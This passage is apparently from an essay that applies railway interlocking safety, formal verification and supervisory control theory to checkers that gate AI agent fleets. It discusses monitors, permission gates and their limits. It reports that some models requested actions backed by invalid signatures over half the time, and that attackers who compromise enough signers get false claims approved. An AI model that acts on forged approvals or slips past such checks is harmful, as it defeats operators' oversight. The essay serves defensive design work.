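Sterling's main theorem is that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every reachable state. This holds whatever the agents propose and in whatever order, even if they hallucinate, their tools malfunction or they follow an attacker's instructions. It also holds if the code that computes the new state has bugs, because the meta-agent checks the result before committing it. The proof is the same induction as for the interlocking, written in the typed lambda calculus, a standard formal model of programs. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proof, and Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions.

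The paper is clear about what the theorem excludes, apart from the badly specified invariants already mentioned:

- Some facts come from outside, such as the official identifier of a software vulnerability. The surrounding software has to record them faithfully.
- The theorem covers safety, not liveness.
- A human reviewer has the authority to approve changes that break the invariants. With a reviewer in the system, the guarantee holds only if each of the reviewer's decisions happens to preserve them. The proof also assumes that all activity stops while the reviewer decides.
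- Real software has bugs. Sterling recommends a second layer that watches each agent for exactly the behaviour that the design is meant to prevent.

When setting a route, an interlocking commands the points and then waits for confirmation that they have moved. Sterling's theorem covers only the state that the meta-agent records, so any confirmation that the outside world matches that record has to come from the surrounding software.

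Software agents can have limited authorities too. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a language for permissions that run out. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once, at the address in a designated directory. The checker marks the permission as used before the email goes out, and a failed attempt still counts as the one use.

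These permissions are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the checker always uses the first permission that fits. The list has a permission for B, followed by one for A. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the first permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time. Operators therefore have to check how any change affects whole sequences of actions, as engineers check a route against all the others in the table.

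### Code or a language model as the checker

The operator could instead give the rules to a language model and ask it to approve or refuse each action. Some existing agent frameworks do this, according to Sterling.

Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compare ordinary code with a language model as the decision-maker. They wrote 24 synthetic cases about protein engineering and a policy that determines the right action in each. Code that applied the policy was right in all 24 cases. A language model that saw the facts but not the policy was right in 24.2% of 120 runs, five for each case. The paper's abstract presents this as the advantage of executing a policy over asking a model to apply it. But the same model was right in all 120 runs when it was given the policy. The experiment shows that the decision-maker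 needs the policy, but it gives no evidence that code applies the policy more accurately than the model does.

The better argument for code is that engineers can prove what it will do on every input. Even if the 120 runs were independent, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, a fleet that takes ten million actions a day would make about 250,000 wrong decisions a day.

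Shan and colleagues also tested what a checker should do when some facts are unknown. Three models read the same security advisory and each filled in a record with five fields, any of which could be marked "unknown". The checker tried every possible value of each unresolved field and approved an action only if the policy gave the same result each time. In one case, two models recorded the maturity of an exploit as "confirmed" and the third recorded "unknown". A majority vote turned this into "confirmed", and the checker approved an immediate patch. When the system kept the disagreement on record, the policy allowed three different actions depending on the field's value, so the checker did not choose one. An interlocking similarly withholds permission while points are moving.

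The test covered 36 cases, 12 of which should have led to no decision. Majority voting wrongly approved an action in one of those 12 and the checker that kept disagreements did so in none, but this difference is far too small to be significant. Keeping only the last record to arrive led to two to four wrong approvals, depending on the order of arrival. The checker that kept disagreements decided 17 of the 24 answerable cases, compared with 20 under majority voting.

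### A valid permission for a false claim

Many actions by software agents depend on claims, such as "the manager has approved this expense". In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that checks the digital signatures on such claims before it lets an action through. The signatures must be genuine and recent, they must cover this action, and enough of the right people must have signed. The gate cannot independently check whether the claim is true.

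In one experiment, four models attempted 48 tasks that included approvals with invalid signatures. The models differed greatly in how often they requested the action anyway.

| Model | Requested the action | Action went through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

According to the paper, the zeros follow from the design, because every action had to pass the gate and the gate rejects every invalid proof. The table is still a good illustration of complete mediation, since two models that made bad requests more than half the time did no more damage than a model that made no bad requests.

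To get valid signatures on a false claim, an attacker needs to compromise one signer if the rule requires one signature, or two if it requires two out of three. In a test of 80 tasks with Llama, no false claim got through when the attacker controlled too few signers, and every one got through when the attacker controlled enough. The test checked the mechanism with only one model, and its entry criteria could exclude models for being too cautious, so it doesn't show how often other models would act on such a claim.

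Requiring more signatures makes an attack harder, but the gate still counts a lie as an approval if it is properly signed. Likewise, an interlocking could follow its table perfectly and still clear a signal into an occupied section if a faulty track circuit showed that section as empty.

### The cost of checking every action

The check itself takes little time. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues timed tasks of three to five tool calls, where each call had to pass a checker whose core functions have machine-checked proofs. The median task took between 1.3 and 3 milliseconds, including the tools but not the language model. In a working product, *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) found that checks took well under 0.2% of the total time because the model's own calls took nearly all of it.

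Wrongly refusing legitimate work is usually a bigger problem, and how often it happens depends heavily on the rules. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied agents that pick the wrong value from a trustworthy source. For example, a user asks for a summary to go to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A strict check allowed only values that appeared word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 wrong actions but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate ones, because users had referred to people and services by other names. A check with a list of such names blocked all 50 wrong actions and refused none of the legitimate ones.

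That list had gaps. In a separate test with 30 legitimate requests to online services, the improved check let through only 14. A version that granted permission by default completed no more of them and let through 5 of 30 attacks. Referring unclear cases to a person raised the number of legitimate requests completed to 28 and still stopped every attack, but this generously assumes that the person always answers correctly. In the earlier test, the version that asks a person referred 40 of the 50 wrong actions, so its safety depended mainly on somebody spotting the mistake.

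*Kairos* explains that a monitor that can only permit or refuse actions will inevitably block some legitimate work or let some attacks through, because whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. The paper instead proposes holding back an action's effects while the agent continues provisionally. If the monitor later refuses the action, it has to notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the action had taken place.

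Stricter approval rules can also make agents less useful. Under the two-out-of-three rule in one of Zhu and colleagues' studies, Claude went ahead in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. Llama completed every such action in the 80-task test, so the loss seems to depend a lot on the model and the set-up. In other settings, a check may not reduce usefulness at all. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at medium effort, completed all 27 of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues' ordinary GitHub tasks both with and without the checker.

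Refusals are easier to handle on railways because engineers know every route through a junction in advance. A refusal is usually temporary, and train B can have its route once train A has cleared the points. Some refusals to AI agents are also temporary, such as when another agent is using the same file. But nobody can list every legitimate email or payment in advance, and if the rules fail to cover one, the agent will be refused every time it asks until a person intervenes.

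## Proving that the controller's rules are safe

Premise 3 is that the controller's rules preserve the invariant. At the low failure rates required on railways, it would take far too long to check this by running the controller and seeing whether it ever permits something dangerous.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the arithmetic for a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures come at random and at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

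10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too little data for a good estimate of the rate.

Safety Integrity Level 4 is less strict, since it allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would still need about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. This would take 3.4 years with 10,000 copies running continuously, and they would have to start again after every change to the software.

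Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough either. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their target requires a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

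Computing is much cheaper than it was in 1993, so the number of tests may no longer be the main obstacle for software agents. For a controller that makes ten million decisions a day, the level 4 limit allows one dangerous error in about 42 trillion decisions. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 125 trillion tests without an error, which 10,000 processors could finish in five months at a millisecond per test. But something has to judge whether each answer was right, and the tests are evidence only about requests like the ones tested. Agents' requests may change whenever the operator switches to a new model, and an attacker will look for requests that the tests didn't cover.

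*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at safety integrity level 4, although it also says that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are present from the start, and engineers can look for them in the rules instead.

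### A proof for one section of track

Consider one section of track, any number of trains, and a lock that at most one train can hold. At the start every train is outside the section and the lock is free. Only three kinds of step can happen:

- Request: if the lock is free, the controller gives it to a train that asks for it.
- Enter: a train outside the section goes in, which it may do only if it holds the lock.
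- Leave: a train in the section goes out, and the controller frees the lock.

The invariant is that at most one train is in the section. To show that it is inductive, we have to check that every possible step from any state where it is true leads to another such state. The request and leave steps preserve the invariant because neither puts a train into the section.

The Enter rule does not preserve the invariant. Suppose train A is in the section while train B holds the lock. The invariant is true, since only one train is in the section. But B may enter because it holds the lock, which would put two trains in the section.

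This state can never arise, because A must hold the lock to enter and keeps it until it leaves. The system is safe, but the invariant is too weak to prove it. We can instead prove the stronger invariant that any train in the section holds the lock. Every step preserves this invariant, and it implies the original one because only one train can hold the lock.

| Step | Why any train in the section still holds the lock |
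|---|---|
| Start | The section is empty. |
| Request | The lock was free, so the section was empty, and it still is. |
| Enter | The entering train holds the lock. A train already inside would have held it too, so the section was empty. |
| Leave | The departing train held the lock, so it was the only one inside. The section is now empty. |

With two trains, there are 12 combinations of train positions and lock state. The original invariant is true in nine of them, but only five can actually occur. The stronger condition is true in exactly those five.

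If a rule is dangerous, the failed check shows where the danger is. Suppose the controller also freed the lock after five minutes, in case a train had failed to release it. The proof would fail at that step because it can leave A in the section without the lock. B could then get the lock and run into A. Railway policemen made this mistake in the 1830s when they signalled the line clear after a fixed interval. A budget controller makes the same mistake if it takes back an agent's money because a payment has timed out.

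The purchasing agents also need a stronger condition. "Money spent never exceeds $5,000" is not inductive. If the fleet has spent $4,500 and the controller has approved two more purchases of $400 each, the condition is true now but false once both payments go through. "Money spent plus money committed never exceeds $5,000" is inductive, provided the controller checks the sum before each approval and no payment exceeds the approved amount. Sterling's meta-agent, which tests each new state before accepting it, still needs the stronger condition if an approved payment can go through without a second check.

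### Model checking

Finding the right extra condition can be hard. Model checking avoids this by having a computer test the invariant in every state the system can reach. If the invariant fails in one of them, the computer prints the run that led there, called a counterexample. For the toy railway with two trains, the computer would check five states.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. A system with *n* on/off variables has up to 2ⁿ states, so 20 variables allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the model checkers of the 1990s could handle only small railway networks.

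Researchers have found several ways round this. One is abstraction, which means leaving out details that don't affect the property being checked. For example, whether two routes at the north end of a station can conflict usually doesn't depend on the points at the south end, so the model for that check can omit them. Another is decomposition, in which engineers split the network into smaller ones and check each separately.

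A third technique, *k*-induction, uses more earlier states than ordinary induction. The computer checks that the invariant holds in the first *k* states of every run, and that whenever it holds in *k* consecutive states, it also holds in the next. With *k* = 3, the toy railway needs no extra condition. For B to enter while A is inside, B must already hold the lock. B must have taken the lock when it was free and A was already inside. That situation can arise only if another train has just left the section, so two trains were in it before that. The three states before B enters therefore cannot all satisfy the invariant.

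Vu and colleagues tried larger values of *k* on Danish interlockings, but the checks became impractically slow even for small networks. Strengthening the invariant worked much better. Their first attempts had failed because of impossible states, such as a train with a tail but no head, so they added the condition that every train is in one piece, and ordinary induction was then enough. The largest case was a 55-kilometre line with eight stations, 179 routes and about 10⁶⁵¹ possible states, and the proof took five and a half hours. When they planted errors in their models, the computer usually found a counterexample quickly.

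Their model records which sections are occupied instead of following individual trains. The result therefore covers any number of trains of any length.

### Why 2²⁰⁰⁰ states do not matter

Iliasov and colleagues use a tool called SafeCap to apply ordinary induction to the programs inside British interlockings. Each program repeatedly reads the state of the track, points and signals, works out a response, and sends commands to the equipment. SafeCap checks the second step, which differs from place to place.

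The tool turns 55 signalling principles into inductive invariants. One requires every section over a set of points to be clear whenever the interlocking commands those points to move. Another requires the interlocking to lock every part of a route when it sets that route.

For each principle and each way the program can update its state, SafeCap generates a conjecture that if the principle holds before the update, it also holds afterwards. An automatic prover then tries to prove each conjecture. A typical interlocking has about 10,000 updates, which makes roughly half a million conjectures.

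The same interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁶⁰⁰, but SafeCap does not check them one by one. Each conjecture covers every state in which the principle holds, just as one line of the table above covers every state in which a train might enter. The number of conjectures grows in proportion to the size of the system, while each extra on/off variable doubles the number of states.

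The run times for three projects on a 16-core PC show how well this works. Each project has 55 conjectures for every update.

| Interlocking | Routes | State updates | Conjectures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 64 | 4,462 | about 245,000 | 3 seconds |
| X | 140 | 11,078 | about 609,000 | 37 seconds |
| Z | 190 | 112,560 | about 6.2 million | 265 seconds |

Z has only a third more routes than X but ten times as many updates. Iliasov and colleagues found that the way engineers had written the program predicted the difficulty better than the amount of equipment did.

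By 2022, SafeCap had checked 26 British interlockings. Six of these checks were trials, in which it consistently found known errors, including some that had been planted, in minutes, where manual checking would take weeks. The other 20 were for live signalling projects.

An experienced signalling engineer has to sort through the violations that SafeCap reports, because not all of them are mistakes. Some are false alarms, although the prover fails to prove fewer than one in 10,000 provable conjectures. Others are vulnerabilities, where the program is safe only because of a rule somewhere else, and an engineer who later changed that rule might not realise what depended on it. Some are deliberate exceptions, for instance to let one train couple to another. Operators of AI fleets would probably want exceptions too, such as for an emergency purchase that goes over budget, and each exception is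 a step that the proof doesn't cover.

In 2022 SafeCap was still advisory, so engineers used it in addition to manual checks and tests.

### Building software together with its proof

SafeCap checks programs that have already been written. With the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced, engineers write the program and its proof together. They begin with a mathematical description of what the software must do, then add detail in stages until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. Each stage generates proof obligations, statements the engineers must prove before they can rely on that stage.

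The best-known example is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro. Its train protection software locates trains, manages their movement authorities, supervises their speed and applies the brakes. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the software took more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations. Engineers had to prove 8.1% of these, or about 2,250, by hand, and computers proved the rest automatically. The software for the shuttle at Roissy airport was larger, with 183,000 lines and 43,610 obligations, but only 3.3%, or about 1,440, needed manual proofs.

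On both projects, the engineers relied on proofs for the safety-critical components instead of unit testing, which means testing the parts of a program separately. They still tested how the components worked together and how the whole system behaved.

Proving the rules safe doesn't have to make a project more expensive. Siemens used the B method for the Canarsie Line of the New York subway, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the same tracks. The Siemens team concluded that the whole project, including certification, cost less than it would have with conventional methods.

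### Checking the data

Most railway software is generic, and engineers adapt it to each site with configuration data such as track layouts, speed limits and interlocking tables. Correct software can still be dangerous if this data is wrong, so proving only the software correct isn't enough.

Railways now routinely check this data against formal rules by computer. In an early test, Siemens engineers deliberately corrupted the data and expected their tool, ProB, to find three errors. It found four, including a real one that manual review had missed. Some suppliers also run a second, independent tool in case the first has a fault.

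An agent controller would need the same treatment, because much of what an operator changes from day to day is data, such as spending limits, lists of approved recipients, and which agents may use which tools. If an operator types $50,000 instead of $5,000, a proved controller will still enforce the wrong limit. Formal rules can't determine which figure the operator meant, but they could catch some typing errors by requiring that the agents' allowances add up to no more than the fleet's budget.

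### Proofs for any layout and any number of agents

An interlocking's layout stays the same for years, but a fleet may gain or lose a hundred agents in an hour, and the proof should not have to be repeated each time. The proof for the toy railway already holds for any number of trains, since no step depends on that number.

Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024), in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, tried to prove that signalling rules are safe for whole stations, as part of a project with the company that manages Italy's railway network. Their model allows any number of routes and tracks. A route can become active only if all its tracks are free and point in the right direction, and activating it locks them. They aimed to prove that two routes that share a track are never active together.

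As with the toy railway, this property is true but not inductive. It becomes inductive once we add the lock condition that no active route uses a free track. A model checker designed for systems of unknown size found this condition automatically in less than a second, although the researchers had first simplified the model by hand.

This was an artificial example with only two kinds of component. The researchers had tried to verify the real software for individual stations, but it was too large. Also, no algorithm can settle every question about systems of arbitrary size. A spending controller is probably much easier to verify than a station, though, because it can treat all the agents alike and they share only a running total.

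### What the proofs establish

A successful SafeCap run does not prove that trains will never collide. Iliasov and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to verify the absence of collisions and derailments in the strictest sense. Drivers can read a signal only from a short distance and sometimes misjudge their braking, and trains differ in how quickly they stop. Some operations, such as coupling two trains, bring them so close that safety depends on staff following procedures.

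SafeCap checks the interlocking against agreed signalling principles. The evidence that those principles prevent accidents comes from expert review, risk assessment and long experience of running railways. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because companies have been running large fleets of AI agents for a very short time and have no comparable principles. They could prove that a controller follows its rules, but they would have much less reason to believe that the rules are the right ones.

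Vu and colleagues prove that there are no collisions or derailments, but only in a model that assumes trains follow the actual position of the points, stop at closed signals, never reverse, never come apart and never jump over a section. The last assumption amounts to assuming that train detection works, because if a detector fails, a train can seem to vanish from one section and reappear further on.

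Each of these is an environment assumption, a statement about the world outside the controller that a proof takes as given. The toy railway has them too. Suppose we add a step called cancel, in which the controller takes the lock back from a train that has not yet entered. The proof still holds, because the toy model has no braking distances and assumes that a train without the lock stays out. On a real railway, approach locking forbids this step once a train is close.

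SafeCap's results also depend on how people build the railway. Iliasov and colleagues list these application constraints, among others:

- Installers must place the trackside equipment as the signalling plans show.
- They must wire the interlocking's inputs and outputs to the equipment that the data names.
- If the plans show two sets of points as always moving together, the wiring must make them do so.

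If an installer swaps two wires, the interlocking may lock one set of points and move another. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to that junction. A software fleet's controller would have the same problem if it checked the balance of one account while the agents spent from another.

### Finding the hidden assumptions

Unwritten assumptions are the most dangerous. Event-B, which extends the B method from software to whole systems, helps engineers find them. An Event-B model can include both the real world and the controller's record of it, and engineers have to prove that the two stay consistent.

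In the toy railway, this would mean modelling the trains' positions separately from a detector's reports. The controller would free the lock when the detector reports that the section is clear. The proof for that step would then fail, because nothing in the model prevents the detector from reporting "clear" while a train is still there. To complete the proof, the engineers would have to add the assumption that this never happens, and they could then ask the detector's manufacturer whether it is true.

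Alstom, a French train manufacturer, needed a model like this for one of its train control systems. Its engineers had already used the B method to prove that the software matched its specification, but this proof did not show that the specification would keep trains apart. Event-B models linked the trains' actual positions to the protected zones that the software calculated around them.

Engineers at the French company CLEARSY used Event-B on New York's Flushing Line to uncover critical assumptions about how the subsystems behaved, and passed those assumptions on to the people responsible. In a project for the Paris Métro, they worked out the smallest set of assumptions that would guarantee each safety property. A smaller set is useful because somebody has to check and maintain every assumption.

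For a spending controller, the list would include "a payment that the provider reports as failed never goes through later" and "no agent has another way to pay". AI agents can break the second in ways that trains cannot.

### AI makes proofs cheaper

Until recently, such proofs took years of expert work, which was a good reason to doubt that anyone would do all this for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), too many for a person to check line by line.

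Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because a small, separately verified program checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid. The model then has to try again. An unreliable AI system can therefore produce a reliable proof, just as a controller can use an unreliable agent if it checks every action.

The libraries came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, the program exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the code checks as it runs).

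A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are far more widely used but harder to model. Both projects' proofs are about the finished machine code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler that produced it.

AI has also begun to verify software for agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude to formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are timing errors that can let two agents spend the same money. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs but doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof covers only its own model and specification, and as proofs become easier to produce, writing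 the model and specification becomes the bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

The difference between these meanings is large for an agent controller, because it can overspend the budget without crashing. A proof that it never crashes would be useful for premise 6. To get a stronger result, the engineers could write the budget rule into the code as an assertion that money spent plus money committed never exceeds the limit. Proving that no assertion fails would then prove premise 3 for the controller's own record.

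This would be harder than the published proofs, which concern programs that process one input and exit. A controller runs for months and handles many requests at once, so its proof would need an inductive invariant like the one for the toy railway. But the Line 14 engineers did something similar in the 1990s, with about 2,250 proofs by hand, and AI can now do much of that work. An operator will probably find it harder to specify what the controller must prevent, and to list everything that must be true of the payment provider, the network and the agents for the proof to apply.

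## What the controller can see and what it can prevent

Premise 4 is that the controller's picture of the fleet is accurate and up to date, and that the controller can prevent what it must. The proofs in the previous section mostly assume this. Control theorists have worked out what a controller can still guarantee when it misses some events and cannot stop others. Ramadge and Wonham founded this theory, called supervisory control, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). It covers systems that change through distinct events, such as a train entering a section or an agent sending a payment. The central controller, or supervisor, observes the events so far and decides which events to allow next. It can block events but cannot make them happen.

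### Events the controller cannot prevent

The theory divides events into controllable ones, which the controller can block, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) gives machine breakdowns and lost network packets as examples of uncontrollable events.

Let *L* be the set of all sequences of events that can physically happen, and *K* the smaller set that the operator is willing to permit. *K* is controllable if, for every sequence *s* in *K* and every uncontrollable event *u*,

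if *su* is in *L*, then *su* is in *K*.

Here *su* means *s* followed by *u*. In other words, events the controller cannot prevent never lead out of the permitted set. A controller that sees every event can hold the system to exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable.

When *K* is not controllable, the operator can allow only part of it. Ramadge and Wonham proved that *K* always has a largest controllable part. A controller that allows all of that part is the most permissive safe controller.

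A small railway shows how to find it. A line has sections 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a signal at the entrance to each. Train B is standing in section 3, and train A is following it. The controller can set a signal to red, but it can't stop A from sliding past on wet rails. Suppose a train that overruns a signal always stops within the next section and then waits for permission to move. The invariant is that no two trains are ever in the same section.

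The table shows why A can't safely enter section 2, even though the section is empty. A rule that lets A into any empty section is therefore unsafe.

| Train A, while B is in section 3 | Is the invariant true? | What an overrun would do | Is the state acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in section 1 | Yes | A stops in section 2, behind B | Yes |
| Stopped in section 2 after an overrun | Yes | None possible, because A is waiting | Yes |
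| Moving in section 2 | Yes | A enters section 3 and may hit B | No |
| In section 3 | No | Already too late | No |

We start by ruling out the last state, which breaks the invariant. We also have to rule out the third, because an event the controller can't block leads from it to the last. No overrun leads from either of the first two states to the third, so we can stop. The controller can prevent the third state by not letting A enter section 2, or restart in it, while B is in section 3.

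A train may enter a section only if that section and the next are both empty. Railway engineers call the extra clear track an overlap, and the Danish interlocking tables list it for each route.

An overlap keeps trains further apart, so the line can carry fewer of them. If trains could overrun by two sections, the controller would have to keep two spare sections clear. If they could overrun by any distance, no gap would be enough. With A and B already on the line, we would have to rule out the starting state too, and no safe controller would exist. Ramadge and Wonham allow for this case, since the largest controllable part of *K* may be empty.

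Agents can also overrun what the controller approved. Suppose the purchasing agents have $5,000 to spend on $400 hotel bookings, and a hotel can add up to 10% in charges after the controller has approved a booking. Twelve bookings would cost $4,800 at the approved price but could cost up to $5,280 with the added charges, so the controller has to reserve $440 for each booking and can approve only 11. Khan's generous reservations for model calls are overlaps of the same kind. If a supplier can charge any amount to a card it has on file, no reserve is large enough, and the controller has to stop agents from giving out the card number.

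### Events the controller cannot see

The controller may also fail to see an event. If two histories differ only in events that it cannot see, they look the same to it, so it has to make the same decision after both. This is a problem when an action is acceptable after one of those histories and forbidden after the other. *K* is observable if that never happens. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the basic theorem that a controller can hold the system to exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable and observable.

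Suppose an agent must not email anyone outside the company after it has read customer records. If the controller sees every read, it can allow both actions and block outside email only after a read. Now suppose the controller can switch off access to the records but gets no log of who has read them. While the records are open, it has to block all outside email, since the agent may already have read them. To allow outside email, it has to close the records before the agent can read them.

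Both options are safe, but each allows something that the other forbids. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that this is typical. A controller that sees every event has a single most permissive safe solution, but one that misses events generally does not. Computing a good solution can also be impractically slow for large systems. The operator would do better to start logging the reads, which removes the need to choose between the two options.

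### How the Washington Metro lost a train

On 22 June 2009, near Fort Totten station in Washington, the Metro's automatic train control system failed to detect a stationary train. The next train ran into it, and nine people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the failure to a track circuit.

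This circuit sent a coded audio signal through the rails from a transmitter to a receiver, and the system treated the section as occupied when a train's wheels kept the signal from arriving. But the transmitter's electronics had begun to oscillate, producing an unwanted signal that reached the receiver through the equipment rack instead of the rails. This signal was similar enough to the real one that the system treated the section as empty.

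Technicians had replaced part of the circuit five days earlier and then raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get it working. The new setting was within the specification, but it made the false signal so strong that the circuit missed almost every train from then on.

For five days this caused no accident. An undetected train received no speed command, which its equipment treated as an order to stop, but the trains had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. Train 214 entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, below its permitted 45, because of congestion ahead. It stopped with its whole length inside the 738-foot section. The system then commanded train 112, behind it, to run at 55 mph. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden train 214 until it was too late to stop.

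The software that set the speeds could not distinguish an empty section from the one with train 214 in it, because it used the current readings and ignored past ones. A train had entered the section and had not appeared beyond it, so it had to be still inside, since trains do not disappear. Vu and colleagues' proof relies on the same fact when it assumes that no train jumps over a section. A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's theory bases each decision on the whole sequence of events it has observed, so it could have treated the section as occupied until a train came out.

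The computers in the control centre did keep a history, and they raised an alarm when a track circuit seemed to have missed a train. There were about 3,000 of these alarms a week, plus about 5,000 for circuits that showed a train where there was none. The alarms had low priority and cleared themselves. The software also created and deleted more than 1,000 non-existent trains a week, so its designers had made it remove a train from the display, without an alarm, if the train went undetected for 30 seconds. The NTSB concluded that nobody in the control centre could have been expected to notice the danger.

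After two near-collisions in 2005 at another place where a circuit failed to detect trains, Metro engineers developed a test that would have found the fault. None of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about the test.

The NTSB points out that fail-safe design requires the designer to foresee every way the system can fail catastrophically. A 1980 analysis for the Metro was meant to identify events that could lead to collisions, but it omitted faults inside the track circuits, so the equipment was not fail-safe against them.

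### Delay

Even a correct picture can be out of date, and an order to stop takes time to arrive. Suppose a train is travelling at *v* metres per second, its brakes take effect after a delay of *τ* seconds, and it then slows by *b* metres per second squared. It needs

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) metres

to stop. At 30 m/s, with a 2-second delay and braking at 0.5 m/s², that is 60 + 900 = 960 metres. The controller therefore has to decide at least 960 metres before the danger. Most of that distance comes from the brakes, so doubling the delay would add only another 60 metres.

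Unlike trains, software agents have no momentum, but they can keep acting until a revocation reaches them. If *n* agents each take *r* actions a second and the revocation takes *τ* seconds to arrive, they can take up to *nrτ* more actions. For 1,000 agents each taking two actions a second, a 5-second delay allows up to 10,000 more actions.

A controller that checks every action separately, as Sterling's does, avoids this problem because it can refuse the next action. Revocation matters when the operator grants agents authority in advance, such as an access token that lets an agent use a service repeatedly without asking again. The operator can then limit the damage by making each authority expire quickly or capping the number of actions it allows. In the table's scenario, each of the 1,000 agents holds one authority when the controller decides to stop them, and the controller issues no more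 after that.

| Authority held by each agent | Most actions after the decision to stop |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, with a revocation that arrives after 5 seconds | 10,000 |
| Valid for 3 actions | 3,000 |
| Valid for 1 second | 2,000 |
| Valid for 1 action | 1,000 |

The last three limits hold even if the revocation never arrives, as long as the services the agents use reject expired or used-up authorities. A train's movement authority has the same advantage.

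Shorter lifetimes mean more traffic. With one-second authorities, the controller has to issue 1,000 renewals a second. Cutting the lifetime to a tenth of a second would reduce the number of possible actions to 200 but require 10,000 renewals a second.

Short lifetimes also work only if new authorities arrive much faster than revocations. They may when a service downloads its list of revoked tokens every five seconds but can issue a new token almost at once. If every message takes five seconds, a one-second authority expires before the agent gets it. The operator then has to cap the number of actions instead, and the agents spend much of their time waiting. An agent that gets three actions and waits ten seconds for each new authority completes at most 0.3 actions a second, compared with two before.

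A cap works best when it is measured in units of harm. A cap on the number of actions would treat 3,000 small payments, which may be harmless, the same as 3,000 deletions, which probably are not. For a shared budget of $5,000, the controller could give each of the 1,000 agents authority to spend $5. The fleet could not then overspend, even if the controller lost contact with every agent. This is escrow again, with the advantage that the controller can issue the money in small amounts as agents need it.

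Delay affects the controller's information as well as its ability to stop actions. If reports arrive five seconds late, the record may be missing up to 10,000 of this fleet's actions. If each can cost two cents, the controller needs to keep $200 in reserve. Ramadge and Wonham note that a single best controller may no longer exist once the theory includes communication delays.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

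Some rules are impossible to enforce by watching and blocking, however fast the controller is. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps the program has taken, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

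Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that are broken at an identifiable point. They can't enforce a liveness property such as "every approved purchase eventually goes through", because there is no step at which blocking would help.

A controller can't enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. The difference matters for deadlines. "Every approved purchase goes through within 24 hours" is a safety property, but the passage of time can violate it, and no controller can block that. The controller could refuse to approve purchases that look likely to be late, but to guarantee the deadline it would need an environment assumption about how quickly suppliers respond.

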